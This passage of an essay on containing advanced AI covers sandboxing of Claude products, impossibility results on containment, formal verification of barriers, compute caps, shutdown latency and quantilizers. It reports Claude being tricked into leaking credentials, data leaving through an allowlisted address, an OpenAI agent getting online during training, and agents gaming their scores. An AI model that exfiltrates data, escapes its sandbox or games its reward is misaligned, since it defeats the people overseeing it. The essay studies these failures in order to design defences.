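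| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine, which is software that imitates a separate computer | A folder the user selects and approved network addresses |

The chat service is the most isolated and can do the least. A coding assistant that could not touch the programmer's files would be of little use, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. So Anthropic tries to limit the damage a failure could do, and accepts that Claude could still ruin the files in the folder it works on.

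Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have rejected a year earlier. It says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing with the model's abilities and access. Holding back also means giving up more once a system can do work that used to need a whole team. In the terms of the original argument, the company is increasing both capability and power and relying on premise 5 to fail more often.

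Human approval was a weak restriction. At first, Claude Code asked its users before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, and they approved about 93% of the requests. The more requests they saw, the less attentive they became. Anthropic then added the sandbox, which let Claude work freely within fixed limits, and the number of requests fell by 84%. Isolation made the product more convenient here, which Babcock and colleagues had little hope of.

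Barriers also work when the system does not detect that its actions are harmful. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions that looked like routine work, and Claude sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model had no obvious reason to refuse. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and on which files Claude could read would have helped. Anthropic keeps the user's passwords outside the virtual machine it uses for Cowork, so no search inside the machine can find them.

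An approved connection can permit more than it seems to. Outsiders showed Anthropic that data could leave Cowork through a network address the product needs to work, even though the sandbox had followed its rules. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a list of destinations, and now thinks of each entry as permission to do everything someone can do there. It has since narrowed the entry for that address.

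Isolation has drawbacks even when it works. The first version of Cowork ran all of Claude's software inside the virtual machine, so any failure when the machine started made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the main program outside and kept inside only the programs that Claude writes and runs. Anthropic says this change made little difference to security. Customers also complained that the isolation kept their own security software from seeing what Claude was doing. They can retrieve records of events afterwards, but they can't watch live. Designers therefore have to decide how much visibility they are willing to lose for each part of the system they isolate.

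Anthropic found that widely used isolation software had been dependable and that the failures were in the parts it had written itself. But Babcock and colleagues reported in 2017 that every major isolation tool they examined had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. Security researchers quoted in Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) found that an ordinary virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because it exposes too much software to attack. Designers can expose less by removing features that the system does not need, which also makes it more realistic to prove things about the remaining barrier.

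## What can be proved about a barrier

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. The paper concludes that total containment of a superintelligent machine is impossible in principle. The proof does not depend on how fast the machine runs.

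The proof relies on a 1936 result by Alan Turing. He asked whether a single program could predict, for every program and input, whether that program would eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, Halt, exists. We can then write a program, C, that takes the text of any program P and uses Halt to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input. C runs forever if P would stop, and otherwise stops at once.

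When C is given its own text, it runs forever if Halt answers that it will stop, and stops if Halt answers that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. The daughter could make any prediction of her bedtime wrong in the same way, provided her parents had to tell her the prediction first.

### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca and colleagues showed that anyone with a perfect test for harm could use it to build Halt. The argument goes as follows:

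1. Suppose a program called Harm always finishes and always gives the right answer to whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and suppose we want to know whether T ever stops.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
4. T can't harm anyone while it is sealed off, so the new program does harm only if T stops.
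5. Apply Harm to the new program. "Yes" means that T stops, and "no" means that it runs forever.
6. Harm therefore solves Turing's problem for every T and I, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

To judge every program correctly, Harm would have to settle open problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is equivalent to an inequality that must hold for every whole number, so a program can look for a counterexample by trying one number after another. Suppose the program deletes the family's photos as soon as it finds one. Until November 2026, nobody could have told the parents whether this program would ever delete anything. Claude's proof of the hypothesis shows that it never will. A perfect test could have given that answer long before the proof, and could also settle every other open question that a program can test by searching for a counterexample in this way.

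To apply the theorem to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program, that the state of the world can supply it with any input, and that at least one of the operations available to it harms people. This assumption grants the machine the power that a barrier is supposed to take away. If nothing the machine can do would hurt anyone, nobody can write the program in step 3. But it is difficult to be sure that its actions are all harmless, since Vinge's prisoner needed only to give advice.

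### What the theorem leaves possible

Turing's result doesn't rule out predicting what a particular program will do. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are tiny abstract computers that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote the paper, experts had identified the busy beavers with up to four states, but didn't know whether about 40 five-state machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. It covers all of the nearly 17 trillion five-state machines and shows that any still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever.

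It is much harder to determine whether six-state Turing machines stop than five-state ones. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a six-state machine that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops, so nobody could run it long enough to see it stop. The work needed to decide whether a machine stops grows without limit as machines get larger, and any AI system is vastly larger than these.

We can decide whether a program will perform some forbidden operation in its first trillion steps by running it in isolation for that long and checking. In principle, we don't even need the time limit on a real computer. Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever, so we can stop checking once a state repeats.

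Checking every possible state of a computer's memory is impractical, because even one kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ of them. A trial run tests only one input, and designers can't list every state of the world that a system might face. The harm may also come after the program has stopped, when somebody acts on its answer.

A more useful way around the theorem is a gate that blocks any program it can't prove safe. The theorem rules out a gate that always gives an answer and is always right, but not one whose only mistakes are blocking safe programs. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes such a gate, because it requires a control strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. By that definition, a gate that blocks a harmless program has failed, though few people worried about a disaster would agree.

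Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues concede in the 2021 version of their paper that approximate solutions exist, and that the best case leaves "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But none of those errors has to be a harmful program getting through, because a gate can refuse every program. The earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), lacked this concession and described containment, not just "total" containment, as impossible.

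How much harm the refusals do depends on what has to pass the gate. The rulebook result on AI-written programs showed that every such gate must reject some safe programs. This one would have rejected the photo program until November 2026, although the program was always harmless. Linux uses a gate of this kind. Users may load small programs into the core of the operating system only if an automatic checker can establish that they will finish and stay within their own memory. Programmers often have to rewrite a harmless program before the checker will accept it, which is annoying but tolerable.

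Nobody has a proof that a large language model will never give a harmful answer, so a gate that required such a proof would refuse every such model. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because, they argue, it works only for very restricted programs and inputs, whereas people want superintelligent machines to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They are probably right about the machine, but the barrier around it can be short and simple, and designers can prove properties of the barrier without proving anything about the machine.

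### Yampolskiy's case against control

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the containment guidelines that divided isolation into light, medium and heavy, thinks the problem extends far beyond one theorem. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gathers arguments from many fields that people can never fully control advanced AI.

Yampolskiy concludes that no degree of human control over an AI system offers both full control and full safety. For example, when a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car under the most literal kind of control stops in the middle of the motorway. A more sensible car pulls over where it is safe, and a more perceptive one infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next services. At the other extreme, the car takes the passenger to the gym without being asked, because exercise would do them good. The passenger decides less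 as the car gets better at looking after them. Yampolskiy also argues that perfect obedience is impossible, because a system ordered to "disobey" can't comply whatever it does.

The order to disobey is a puzzle about one sentence, and a system harms nobody by failing to carry it out. The car example is a better argument, but it is about directing a system, and a barrier only has to limit one. The parents can know that the router is off without controlling how their daughter spends her evening.

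Yampolskiy holds that even if people could build a safe system, they could not prove it safe, a claim that bears more directly on barriers. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a real system of human-level generality would stay close to its original goal. Goertzel makes an exception for imaginary designs that need more computing power than anyone could supply. He adds that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

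This claim looks right so far for the goals of an advanced AI, but it is much less convincing for everything complex. Even if a program is too complicated for anyone to understand, people can prove that it will never change a protected file if every attempt it makes to change a file has to pass through one small check. They need to understand the check and know that the program has no way around it.

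### A proof that covers every input

Suppose the parents get tired of switching off the router and write a small program to do it. The program receives a user's name and the time, counted in minutes since midnight, and permits a connection if

the user is a parent, or the minute is below 1,320

The parents want to prove that from ten at night (minute 1,320) until midnight, the program connects only parents. Take any user who is not a parent and any minute from 1,320 to 1,439. The first condition is false because the user is not a parent, and the second is false because the minute is not below 1,320, so the program refuses.

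These few lines cover every name anyone could type. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible twenty-letter names, and testing all of them at each of those 120 minutes would take some 76 billion years at a trillion tests a second. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a test for harm would have to simulate the program it examines, but this proof works without running the program. A system that tries a trillion names a second will fail just as one that tries a million will, because there is no exception to find. For these inputs, premise 4 of the original argument is false.

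At midnight the minute count returns to zero, which is below 1,320, so the daughter's tablet connects. The theorem her parents proved is still true, but it doesn't cover the hours after midnight. If they change the second condition to "the minute is at least 420 and below 1,320", they can prove that the program blocks the tablet from ten at night until seven in the morning.

Formal verification applies the same reasoning to real programs, which have thousands of branches and loops. Somebody writes a specification, an exact statement of the property they want. A person or an AI then looks for a proof that the program has that property, and a second program, the proof checker, verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.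 Designers can therefore let a system they don't trust search for proofs at any speed, provided they trust the checker and the specification.

### seL4 and the 123 libraries

Until recently, the main obstacle to verifying software was the labour. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can reach. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and fewer than two lines of verified code per person per working day.

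The original proof of the seL4 kernel, completed in 2009, showed that the kernel's code does what its specification describes, whatever the programs running on it do. Later proofs showed that a program can't read or change data without permission, however cleverly it behaves. This is very close to what a designer wants from a sandbox. The proofs assume that the processor works as its manual describes, and they don't cover what a program might learn from how long operations take.

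In 2015 the US defence research agency DARPA gave professional hackers six weeks and access to one compartment of the computer on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. They failed to disrupt the rest of the computer. Six weeks of human effort is a slow search by current standards, so for the properties they cover, the proofs are much better evidence than the test.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for example to read images or unpack compressed files. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had fuzz tests for these libraries. A fuzz test feeds a library huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes, so passing it shows only that no input tried so far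 has caused a crash. The Theorem project converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the libraries met them for all inputs up to a fixed size, in some cases after repairing bugs that the tests had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a proof that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proof applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. RISC-V is an open processor design that is simpler than the ones in most laptops.

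| The theorems cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs built from the libraries | Other programs that use the libraries differently |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong results from a program that exits normally |
| A model of one processor design and of Linux | Other processors, and faults in real ones |

Testing could not have established that no input under 64 MB causes a crash, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. An attacker who searches them for a crash will not find one unless the proof's model of the processor or of Linux is wrong. But a barrier has to do more than avoid crashing, since a permission check that never crashes could still approve every request.

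Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). This is a stronger result because it covers what the code produces as well as whether it crashes. OpenNET reports that the proofs for the whole project total about 180 million lines, which no person is going to read. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed some 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 for each instruction.

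The processor design is a real limitation, since most servers use x86 chips, whose instruction set is notably harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering everything an ordinary x86 program does under Linux, from start to finish. Like Anthropic's project, this one proves properties of the compiled program, so a fault in the compiler (the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions) can't undermine the result.

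Cost is also still an obstacle, though a shrinking one. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis finished in May, Yao (2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production software. The 123 libraries appeared five months later. A barrier is a good candidate for spending on verification because it can be far smaller than the software it guards, and a developer can reuse it across AI systems.

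### Plans for provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to extend proof from barriers to nearly everything a dangerous AI might use. Their manifesto, *Provably safe systems*, builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro add hardware that runs only programs that pass this check. Similar checks would control drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA, and a further layer of rules would govern who may change the rules behind these checks.

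They illustrate the plan with an example in which terrorists want an AI's help to make and spread a virus. The AI that designs molecules would release only designs with a proof of safety. The DNA machine would require its own proof before making anything, and the drones would require one before taking off. The attack would have to get past all of these checks. An AI may write the programs and the proofs, but people control the specifications, and no AI may write the proof checker. That last condition is easy to meet, since one existing checker is only 300 lines long.

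Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect to prove much about neural networks, because they consider the insides too messy. They would use the networks to discover methods, then have other AI tools extract those methods and rewrite them as ordinary code that people can verify. This is still the boldest part of their 2023 plan. Companies continue to deploy the networks themselves, and nobody has turned the abilities of a large language model into verified code.

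Tegmark and Omohundro also argue in the manifesto that proof is the only path to control. Kurt Gödel proved that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. The inference is sound for a finite machine, because if the property held, a list of every state the machine can reach would prove it.

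But the argument shows less than intended. Failure to find a proof that a barrier is secure is not evidence of a flaw, because the only proof might be far too long to write down. Some flaws are also practically impossible to find by searching. For example, a lock that opens for the right 128-bit key will open for an intruder who guesses the key. The claim "No intruder ever gets in" is therefore false and has no proof, but an intruder has no realistic chance of getting in by blind guessing.

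*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and many colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell, proposes a more general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of harm, and each part can be more or less rigorous, so the scheme is more flexible than a demand for absolute proof. It also makes explicit how much the guarantee depends on the world model.

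Some of the tools these plans need now exist. A hardware gate is of little use if somebody can swap the approved program after the check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that an answer came from a particular model, which the provider has committed to in advance. These proofs would let a user detect a substituted model or a tampered answer, but they do not show whether the answer is harmless.

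### Where the proofs stop

Most failures of verified software occur just outside what the theorem covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a programmer's test of a compression program that came with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The verified program withstood 105 million test runs. The flaw was in the runtime, the supporting software that programs written in the Lean language rely on, which the theorem assumed was correct. The proof held up impressively, but "verified" did not describe the whole installation. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but takes little confidence from hearing that a system has been formally verified, because people mean such different things by it.

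The specification may leave out what matters, as it did when the parents forgot about midnight. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. A formal statement can differ from the intended one even in mathematics, where people have spent centuries learning to state things exactly. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written results in October 2026, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

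The machine may also behave differently from its model. The router program reads the time as a number from its clock. If a power cut resets the clock to noon, the daughter gets her connection at eleven at night, and the theorem still holds because it is about the number, not the actual time. In 2018 researchers disclosed that most modern processors could leak secrets from one program to another through small differences in timing. Proofs that had left timing out of their model of the processor remained correct, but they did not rule out these leaks. Engineers can add an effect such as timing to the model only after someone has discovered it.

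Formal verification can leave gaps even in systems built to produce proofs. SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. In October 2025, the company announced a formal verification of the system's core components. Cody Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, found that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. The work also had limitations that Succinct knew about and gaps that it learned of only later.

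Harm to people is the hardest thing to specify. It is easier to specify that a program never writes to a certain file, because that translates directly into statements about a computer's memory. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with properties of this sort. They rightly think it quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but the father's passcode is a valid credential whoever types it. Their DNA machine would have to check a proof that a molecule is safe for humans, which is as far out of reach as a formal statement that a new drug is safe.

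A world model with probabilities avoids the need for a perfect description, but it can't remove the dependence on an accurate one. Suppose the verifier proves that a plan's chance of causing harm is at most ε according to the model, and that the model's probability for any event is within δ of the true one. Then

true chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the guaranteed bound is about one in a hundred, and a better proof would not improve it. Designers would have to make the model more accurate, and they would need evidence from outside the proof to know how accurate it is.

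A fast search that has to pass a verifier will look through many plans that the world model rates as safe. If the system's goal favours plans that happen to be harmful, the ones that pass will tend to be those the model wrongly rates as safe, much as the agent trained in a learned copy of a video game learned to exploit the copy's errors. A δ measured on ordinary plans could then be far too small for the plan the search selects. The bound protects people only if δ holds for every plan the system might propose, including the strange ones. Engineers can come close to showing this for a permission check a few lines long, but they have nothing comparable for a model of how people will respond to advice.

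## Limits on computing, time and search effort

A proof holds against a search of any size, but only for the properties it covers. For everything else, designers can try to make the search smaller. They can give the system less computing power, stop its search early, or have it settle for a good option instead of the best one it can find.

### Capping the hardware

Bostrom calls the simplest version of these limits stunting. Alfonseca and colleagues summarise it as running an AI on inferior hardware or having it learn from inferior data. On slower hardware the AI examines fewer options, and with poorer data it has a worse model of the barrier containing it.

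A cap on computing does little to limit a search that tries plans step by step. In the earlier example with 35 choices at every step, taking away 99.9% of the computing would reduce how far ahead a day's search could look from about 11 steps to 9. The same cut would stretch a 213-day search for a 64-bit key to 583 years. So a cap works best when the search has nothing to guide it and success is only just within reach. It is unlikely to prevent the system from finding a short plan that the designers overlooked.

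A cap also stops useful searches. Claude needed about 60 hours to find the weakness in HAWK. A six-hour limit might have prevented the discovery, and HAWK's designers would then have gone on promoting a flawed scheme.

In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2024. An H100 performs roughly a quadrillion operations a second in training, so eight running continuously at that rate for a year would perform about 2.5 × 10²³. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. Eight H100s would take about 40 years to reach the European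 threshold and 400 to reach the Californian one.

These laws allow developers to cross the thresholds but place extra duties on those who do, such as publishing a safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal thresholds of this kind, unlike the company's older Preparedness Framework.

Eight chips are too few to train a leading model but enough to run a capable one. A model with 100 billion active parameters could write up to 40,000 tokens a second on them, enough for 40 plans of 1,000 tokens each. At that rate, it would judge as many plans in about two days as a designer judging one a second would in a working year. A chip limit that keeps people from building dangerous systems may therefore do nothing to contain one that already exists.

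#### How better algorithms erode a cap

A fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result halves every h years, then after t years the cap allows what once took

2^(t/h) times as much computing

If h is one year, which is only an assumption, eight chips ten years from now could do what takes about 8,000 today. A little over five years from now, a one-year run on eight chips would match a present-day run of 10²⁵ operations.

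Progress may not be this smooth. The idea that broke HAWK cut the work by a factor of 67 million, equal to 26 halvings at once, so a regulator who reviewed the cap every year would have had no warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a chip limit will not last, and they also want a ban on research. They argue that even if nobody could build new language models, people could study the existing ones and learn enough about how intelligence works to invent more efficient algorithms. They would also rather set the chip limit too low than too high. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so a low limit would hamper few people, whereas they expect everyone to die if the limit is too high. By that reasoning, the chip limit alone does look like a small sacrifice. The research ban would be a much larger one, because it would also give up algorithms that make harmless uses of AI better and cheaper.

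### Stopping the system in time

If designers let the system run at full speed, people might not switch it off in time when something goes wrong. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned of this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He thought people's understanding of their machines had to keep pace with the machines' performance. If a machine handles information faster than its operators can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

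Wiener's example was a machine that learned to play draughts. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person had not foreseen. Wiener thought people could understand such machines, but he worried that they might do so only long after the machine had finished.

Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he lacks information about where his limbs are. An operator with a working switch is just as helpless if he doesn't know when to use it. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The factory was slow enough to give the owner plenty of time to act, but he lacked the information, so slow reactions are only part of the problem.

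The time a system has for doing damage is the sum of three delays:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

OpenAI has published timings for an incident on 20 September 2026, when one of its agents gained limited internet access during training. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes later and that a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes after that. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The company had the information Wiener worried about within about 15 minutes, and most of the delay came afterwards.

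#### What can happen in 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current safeguards, including a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the central system fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the delay comes from temporarily stored permission checks and that OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero. The report also says that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

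The table compares 35 seconds with the two and a half hours in September. It again assumes 440 tokens a second for a single line of reasoning and 1,000 tokens for each plan.

| Activity | In 35 seconds | In 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent judging plans | 15 plans | 4,000 plans |
| 10,000 agents judging plans | 154,000 plans | 40 million plans |
| One agent giving ten commands a second | 350 commands | 90,000 commands |
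| Copying data over a 10-gigabit link | 44 gigabytes | 11 terabytes |
| Vinge's prisoner, thinking a million times faster than people | 13 months of thought | 285 years of thought |

Judging plans harms nobody, so the commands and the copying matter more. At half a byte per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model is 50 gigabytes, which would take 40 seconds to copy over that link. Cutting the delay from 35 seconds to zero is therefore worth some effort, but a faster switch makes almost no difference if staff take two hours to decide.

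Designers can speed up the decision by stopping the system unless somebody objects. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that time. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. False alarms also interrupt harmless runs. Staff under pressure to keep a run going may clear alerts too readily, like the users who approved 93% of Claude Code's requests.

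Slowing the system's actions is another way to gain time. If the link carried only one megabyte a second, copying the same model would take about 14 hours, and even the response in September would have been quick enough. The system could still think as fast as its hardware allowed. Legitimate work that moved a lot of data would be slower, but many jobs would hardly be affected.

Stan describes a US bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Experts doubt that an emergency switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres designed to keep working when one part fails, and the company may not control all of them. OpenAI's 35-second figure applies to its own research infrastructure, where a model is much easier to stop.

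### Quantilizers

The daughter's table of options assumed that she takes whatever scores highest. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantilizer, which does not always take the highest-scoring action. It starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how often a careful person would take it in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks the actions by its own score and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

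Suppose the daughter ranks her last 200 evenings by how much she enjoyed them and picks one of the top 20 at random to repeat tonight, so q is 10%. On two of the 200 evenings she did something her parents would have forbidden, so an evening picked from the whole list has a 1% chance of being a bad one. Both bad evenings may well be among the top 20, which would raise the chance to its maximum of 2 in 20, or 10%.

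The general bound works in the same way. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer picks it. The actions outside the top fraction drop to zero. Those inside have to make up the whole probability between them, so each becomes 1/q times as likely, or less if it lies right on the boundary:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

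expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the trusted distribution) / q

This bound does not depend on the system's score, so it holds even if that score ranks the most harmful actions highest.

If one action in a million is harmful and q is 1%, the quantilizer's chance of picking a harmful one is at most one in ten thousand. A faster search does not change this. Suppose the system samples a trillion actions from the trusted distribution, of which about a million are harmful. It keeps the best ten billion and picks one of them at random. Even if all the harmful actions are among those ten billion, the chance of picking one is still about one in ten thousand. A maximiser with the same trillion samples also has about a million harmful ones, and it will take one if any of them scores above all the harmless actions.

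#### What a quantilizer gives up

If scores follow a normal distribution, the average score of the chosen action depends on q as follows:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary action | Greatest possible risk, if one ordinary action in a million is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
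| One in a million | 4.9 | No guarantee |

The best of a trillion samples would average 7.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores are accurate, a 1% quantilizer achieves less than half that gain. Lowering q from 10% to 0.1% makes the guarantee a hundred times weaker and adds only 1.6 standard deviations to the average score, which is a reason not to make q very small.

A quantilizer would also pass up most of the exceptionally good options that people rarely choose. DeepMind put the chance of a human player choosing AlphaGo's surprising fifth-line move at about one in 10,000. A 1% quantilizer that used human play as its baseline would have chosen it at most once in a hundred games, even if it rated it the best move.

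MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. The summary also addresses the objection that a system that accepts any option above a certain score might build a maximiser to do the work. A quantilizer is unlikely to do that if building a maximiser is rare in the trusted distribution.

#### Where the bound fails

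The guarantee depends on how rarely the trusted distribution produces harmful actions. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in a million is harmful, somebody would have to examine about three million actions, be able to recognise harm in them, and find none.

The choice of trusted distribution matters a great deal. The formal results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) cover quantilizers when that distribution gives every outcome the same probability. If gaining power opens up more outcomes than giving it up does, then for most goals, most of the top fraction will be outcomes reached by gaining power. A distribution based on what careful people do avoids this, because they rarely try to seize control.

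The bound also applies to only one choice at a time. A system that makes 10,000 choices, each with a one-in-10,000 risk, has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once. The risk can be even greater if the system quantilizes each step of a sequence separately, because a particular sequence of T steps can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as it was before quantilizing. With q at 10% and six steps, that is a factor of a million. This is one reason why, as MIRI acknowledges, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Designers could let the system quantilize over whole plans, but that requires a trusted distribution of plans, which is much harder to collect.

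The derivation also relied on a less obvious assumption, that harm is never negative, so no unscored benefit can cancel it out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proved that if the score leaves out unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, a quantilizer has no guarantee. The trusted actions might look fine on average only because a few did enormous unscored good while others did enormous harm, and the top-scoring fraction might contain only the harmful ones.

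Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which a high score did not mean success. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. In another, a pinball player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Systems trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The 1% quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theorem's guarantee applies. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the systems in the theorem.

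Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied a similar agent that sometimes sees false rewards. It visits every state it can reach, then settles at random in one whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose true rewards range evenly from 0 to 1 and a fraction c of the states show false ones. With the best threshold, 1 − √c, the agent's average true reward is at least

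(1 − √c)²

That is 98% of the maximum if one state in 10,000 is false, 81% if one in 100 is, and 25% if a quarter are. An agent that simply went to the highest reward it saw might end up with nothing even if only one state in 10,000 were false.

Nobody has yet built a quantilizer with a trusted distribution good enough for a dangerous system. According to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, how to train one is an open problem.

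### Best-of-n sampling

Developers already use best-of-n sampling, which is closely related to quantilization. A language model writes n answers and a scoring model picks the best. An answer's chance of being picked is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single sample, so best-of-100 has the same worst-case guarantee as a 1% quantilizer. Both resemble an oracle that may send one of 100 messages, or about 6.6 bits. Anyone who thinks a 6.6-bit channel is too dangerous, or too narrow to be useful, should have the same doubts about a 1% quantilizer.

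Researchers usually measure how far best-of-n departs from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier the chosen answers have become. Let u be the share of ordinary answers that a given answer beats. To win, an answer has to beat the other n − 1, so an answer at position u becomes n uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The average of ln u among the winners is −1/n, so the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) is

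ln n − (n − 1)/n

When a model samples n answers and keeps the best, the standard formula for the KL divergence from its original output distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 for a hundred answers and 26.6 for a trillion. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be well below the formula and can level off as n grows. For example, if a model gives only two different answers, each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however many samples it takes.

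A modest divergence gives little assurance against rare disasters. Drawing a hundred samples can make a given harmful answer at most a hundred times as likely. Drawing a trillion can make it up to a trillion times as likely, yet the formula's value is only about seven times as high.
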